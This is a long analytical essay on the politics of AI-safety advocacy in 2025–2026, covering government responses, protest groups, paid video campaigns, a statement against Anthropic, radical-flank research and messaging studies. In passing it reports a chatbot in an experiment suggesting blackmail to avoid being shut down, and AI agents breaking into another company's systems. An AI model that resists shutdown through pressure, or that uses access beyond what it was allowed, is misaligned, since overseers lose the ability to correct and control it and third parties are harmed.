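Andy Burnham's change of position shows how much events can raise a concern's priority in government. When Burnham was about to take office, the journalist Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. Then OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and attackers, probably using AI, hit Britain's work and pensions department. After Coxon's warning, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By the end of November, Burnham was promising to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda.

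Advocates had helped prepare the government for the break-ins, though they didn't cause them. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis on the Saturday before his appearance. The institute's letter gave him an independent account of the danger. Without the institute, he would have depended much more on what company heads chose to tell him. In Kingdon's terms, accidents put the subject on the agenda, and people who had entered government through an earlier policy window supplied much of the language and the alternatives.

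The same accidents led to a much weaker response in Washington, which suggests that preparation can't make up for hostile politics. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* had already concluded that the window after ChatGPT was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it", and that advocates had failed to protect Biden's order from partisan politics.

Large technology companies also used the policy window to gain influence over policy. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) explains why by applying Kingdon's model to generative AI. In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay arguing that advocates should spend more time persuading politicians.

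Rivalry between states has mostly worked against restraint, though it helped the testers. A government that fears foreign hackers and weapons has reason to find out what a model can do, but much less reason to slow its own companies. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) rejected global governance of AI. The declaration from that summit in New Delhi stressed security and "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reports, whereas Bletchley had stressed safety. In September the G20, chaired by the United States, produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), which begins with productivity and economic growth. Burnham will have to persuade many of the same governments to sign something very different a year later.

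Another opportunity may come sooner in Washington. Democrats take the majority in Congress in January 2027, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wants Congress to act. Federal standards could extend the protections that advocates have won in a few states to the whole country. They could also replace them with weaker ones, since the proposal in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (AGORA, 2026) would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

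## Why did some advocates return to outside pressure, and does it work?

Any AI law that Congress considers in 2027 will face well-funded opposition. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed by April 2026 to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. People worried about AI catastrophe can't match that sum, and until recently they had made little effort to win over voters. Some of them now march, go on hunger strike and pay for YouTube videos. Calling this a "return" to outside pressure slightly overstates the history, since the field had put almost no pressure on anybody before 2023.

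Some advocates returned to outside pressure largely out of disappointment. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the "inside game" of persuading officials and company staff with President Biden's order on AI and Britain's testing institute, but Trump cancelled the order. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US, used to work on environmental policy. He says climate campaigners learned long ago not to let industry "set the narrative", while some people in AI safety still divide AI companies into good and bad ones. MIRI also turned to the public. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers in September 2025, and Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest the following March.

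### Marches, hunger strikes and paid videos

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a pause in building the most advanced AI. Its protests were tiny at first. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, explained that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, but PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at a march between AI companies' offices on 28 February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives a similar figure for the peak, and Pull the Plug, a new group that co-organised the march, claimed 500 over the whole day.

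PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Many of the marchers had come for other reasons, such as data centres' water use or the copying of artists' work. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about how companies develop AI.

In 2025, a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike to protest against AI companies rather than governments. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a short PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore. He said protesters put pressure on a company by coming every day and "by actually being annoying".

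Videos reach far more people than marches do. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It then paid established creators to make videos. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that one of these got 1.6 million views and that an episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, less than a hundredth of what Leading the Future claims to have raised.

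Video views are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, though. Hank Green, SciShow's host, took ControlAI's money and still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Paying per view also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

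The campaigners' demands also grew. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The second condition changed how the issue was framed, because it would let the public refuse superintelligence even if researchers solved the technical problem.

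### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Company heads had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction, but none was likely to sign this one.

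More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the centre's own newsletter. They include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Soares signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI and Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre on existential risk. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The signatories include both people who want to ban AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible.

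*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three grounds that the Center for AI Safety gave. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as one of the company's main advantages. The others are that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

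Anthropic had already answered similar criticism. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, complained that Anthropic had secretly circulated a draft law among legislators, and asked why anyone should trust the company. Dario Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which responsible work on the most advanced models raises standards for the whole industry (Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) summarises the exchange). A spokesperson repeated that defence to Nolan ten days after the statement appeared.

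OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for a race to the top. But when Anthropic dropped its pause promise, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). If he was right, the race had not raised other companies' standards enough for Anthropic to keep its own. Kaplan defended the change publicly, so the signatories' claim that the company weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair.

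The statement drew an impressively wide range of signatories. They agree about what is wrong with Anthropic, but they didn't have to agree on a law or a pause, because the text proposes neither. Verdon's signature certainly doesn't mean he wants AI to slow down. The statement also singles out Anthropic, the company that talks most about danger, although the preamble says its rivals are racing too. Executives at those rivals could conclude that it is safer to say less about danger.

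### How radicals affect moderates

A movement's extreme wing can help its moderates or harm them. Sociologists call both results radical flank effects, a term that Herbert Haines popularised in the 1980s in his work on the American civil rights movement. Haines found that outside donations to moderate civil rights organisations rose sharply in the 1960s, as black militants became prominent and riots broke out in cities. Donors apparently reacted by choosing to support the moderates.

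Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments, published in 2022, with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison and so gained support. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

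A study of real protests found something similar. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group, so other news could explain part of it. Cathy Rogers, one of the researchers, told Transformer about a similar case. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular and, by the group's own account, failed. But her organisation, Social Change Lab, credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes.

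The evidence on violent protest is less encouraging. In 2016, riots happened to break out in Barcelona during a political survey. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before and after, and found that the riots had cut support for the broader protest movement associated with the rioters by about 12 percentage points. Omar Wasow studied American protests of the 1960s. To separate the effect of violence from other differences between places, he used differences in rainfall in April 1968, because rain kept people off the streets after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans that year, whereas peaceful protests in the 1960s had helped the Democrats.

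If the same is true of AI, PauseAI may do less for moderates than its supporters hope. Its demand is radical, but it forbids its members to break the law, and in the experiments moderates looked reasonable because of the radicals' tactics rather than their demands. Blockades might help more, but only if people could tell the radical and moderate groups apart. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that they could, because few outsiders know the field well and the same donors may fund both protesters and policy experts. Participants in the experiments did not have to consider such links.

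Protest could also help safety staff at AI companies, who can present a delay as a way to avoid something worse, such as a boycott or a harsh law. A manager may find it easier to give way to a colleague than to protesters. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, which asked for tools to slow AI down, would be a good place to look for this effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it. But accidents, competition and the employees' own fears could all explain the letter even if protest had no influence.

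### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

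Opponents quickly made the connection that moderates had feared. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers", a word that covers policy researchers as well as protesters. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down. The separation wasn't complete, since both he and the centre's director signed the statement against Anthropic in November 2026.

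The attack doesn't seem to have made governments much less willing to act on AI risk. Illinois enacted its audit law three months later, and by the autumn the White House was asking companies to accept outside checks. But the summer's accidents happened in between and may have hidden any damage. Some people cheered the attack on social media, but that is very weak evidence of what the public as a whole thought. Finding out whether the attack reduced support for the moderates would require a survey like the one in Barcelona, with interviews before and after the event.

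One attack is also poor evidence that warnings about extinction cause violence. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives, and argues that political organisations give angry people something better to do. That is plausible, although this suspect had apparently found such an organisation and was dissatisfied with it.

### Can anyone steer a mass movement?

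Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published his case against a popular movement in September 2025. He thinks campaigners can't hold a large movement to the right demands because those demands keep changing. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on computing power, would now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but people who have marched for it will feel betrayed if their movement does the same.

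He adds that supporters would have no way to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction. Everyone could count road deaths, which let safety campaigners move from seat belts to speed limits. Without such a measure, a movement might drift towards causes with clearer victories, such as opposing technology companies in general. The London march is some evidence for this, since its organisers multiplied the turnout by including people with many other grievances.

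Leicht's most original worry is that paid organising could discredit support that the public already gives freely. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. He thinks they did so because they believed ordinary people opposed it. If AI safety donors had paid to organise that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. He prefers narrow groups that honestly represent a constituency, such as artists or young people, and his model is Encode, whose strategist later challenged Amodei.

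Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this view "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will do something about AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Without voters, workers or customers behind them, AI safety experts can give politicians good arguments but can't reward them for listening or penalise them for refusing. Campos and Schiff made much the same complaint about the field's early years.

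The moratorium vote supports McCoy more than Leicht allows, because senators gave way to a constituency rather than a policy paper. Leicht's argument about changing demands has also weakened. The call to prohibit superintelligence came out a month after his essay and does not depend on a computing threshold, though lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence. His worry about fake support is harder to answer, because opponents can easily find out when a nonprofit pays a popular presenter to cover its cause. Campaigners can disclose who pays and let local groups choose their own demands, but those demands may have little to do with extinction.

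### Extinction, jobs or children?

The public may not want to hear about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall.

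Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", and Transformer repeats this. In their detailed results, the theme was worst or second worst for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they have strong reason to look for messages that work. But the test only ranks messages against each other. It can't show how many people would sign a petition or call a politician after reading one, and even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people.

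Seismic's earlier survey, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, makes extinction look less hopeless as a message. Sixty per cent of respondents worried about what AI would do to relationships, and 57 per cent about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. That fear is common, but people don't rank AI high among the problems facing their country, and they find other messages about AI more persuasive.

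Worry about jobs may not lead to political action either. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Children may be a better subject, since searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Another study by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

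Campaigners who stopped working with institutions partly because doing so had diluted their message are therefore again being advised to talk about something other than their main concern. In 2016 advocates talked to machine-learning researchers about cleaning robots, and now consultants tell them to talk to parents about chatbots. Sherman accepts the advice. He says his main concern is extinction, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The danger is that campaigning on other issues may not lead to action on extinction. A law that keeps children away from chatbots may be a good law, but companies could obey it while racing to build superintelligence.

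Some campaigners still prefer to be direct. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, tells strangers in bars and taxis that he thinks we might all die, and says they usually want to hear more. This is only an anecdote, and a conversation gives him more room to explain himself than a one-line survey message would.

### What has protest changed?

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. Protesters did best when the harm was visible, someone was clearly responsible and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. For example, British students got rid of an algorithm that had set their exam grades in 2020, and the government could use teachers' grades instead. The famous 2023 letter asking for a pause failed. The harm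 was still in the future, and stopping would have threatened the whole industry's business. The sample leaves out disputes that never became public, so it can't be used to estimate a general success rate, but the pattern explains why the most ambitious demands have achieved the least.

| Action | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause | No pause |
| Opposition to the moratorium, 2025 | Let states pass AI laws | The Senate removed it |
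| Call for a ban, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence | No ban |
| London march, February 2026 | Company heads publicly support a pause | In July Amodei signed a call for tools to slow AI if necessary |
| San Francisco protest, November 2026 | Ban recursive self-improvement | Anthropic's share sale went ahead |

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and police arrested about four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Coxon was among the protesters, so the movement now gives people who leave AI companies an alternative to joining another employer. The statement Amodei signed in July was closer to what the London marchers wanted than anything he had signed in 2023, but nobody has shown that the marchers influenced him. ControlAI's *Anthropic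 did not call for a pause on AI* warns that such statements let companies please a worried audience without committing to anything.

The clearest success for outside pressure is the defeat of the moratorium, but safety campaigners played only a small part in it. Leicht credits Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn with channelling most of the popular opposition, and says PauseAI's contribution was slight by comparison. If the moratorium had passed, California, New York and Illinois would have found it much harder to enact their AI laws since then.
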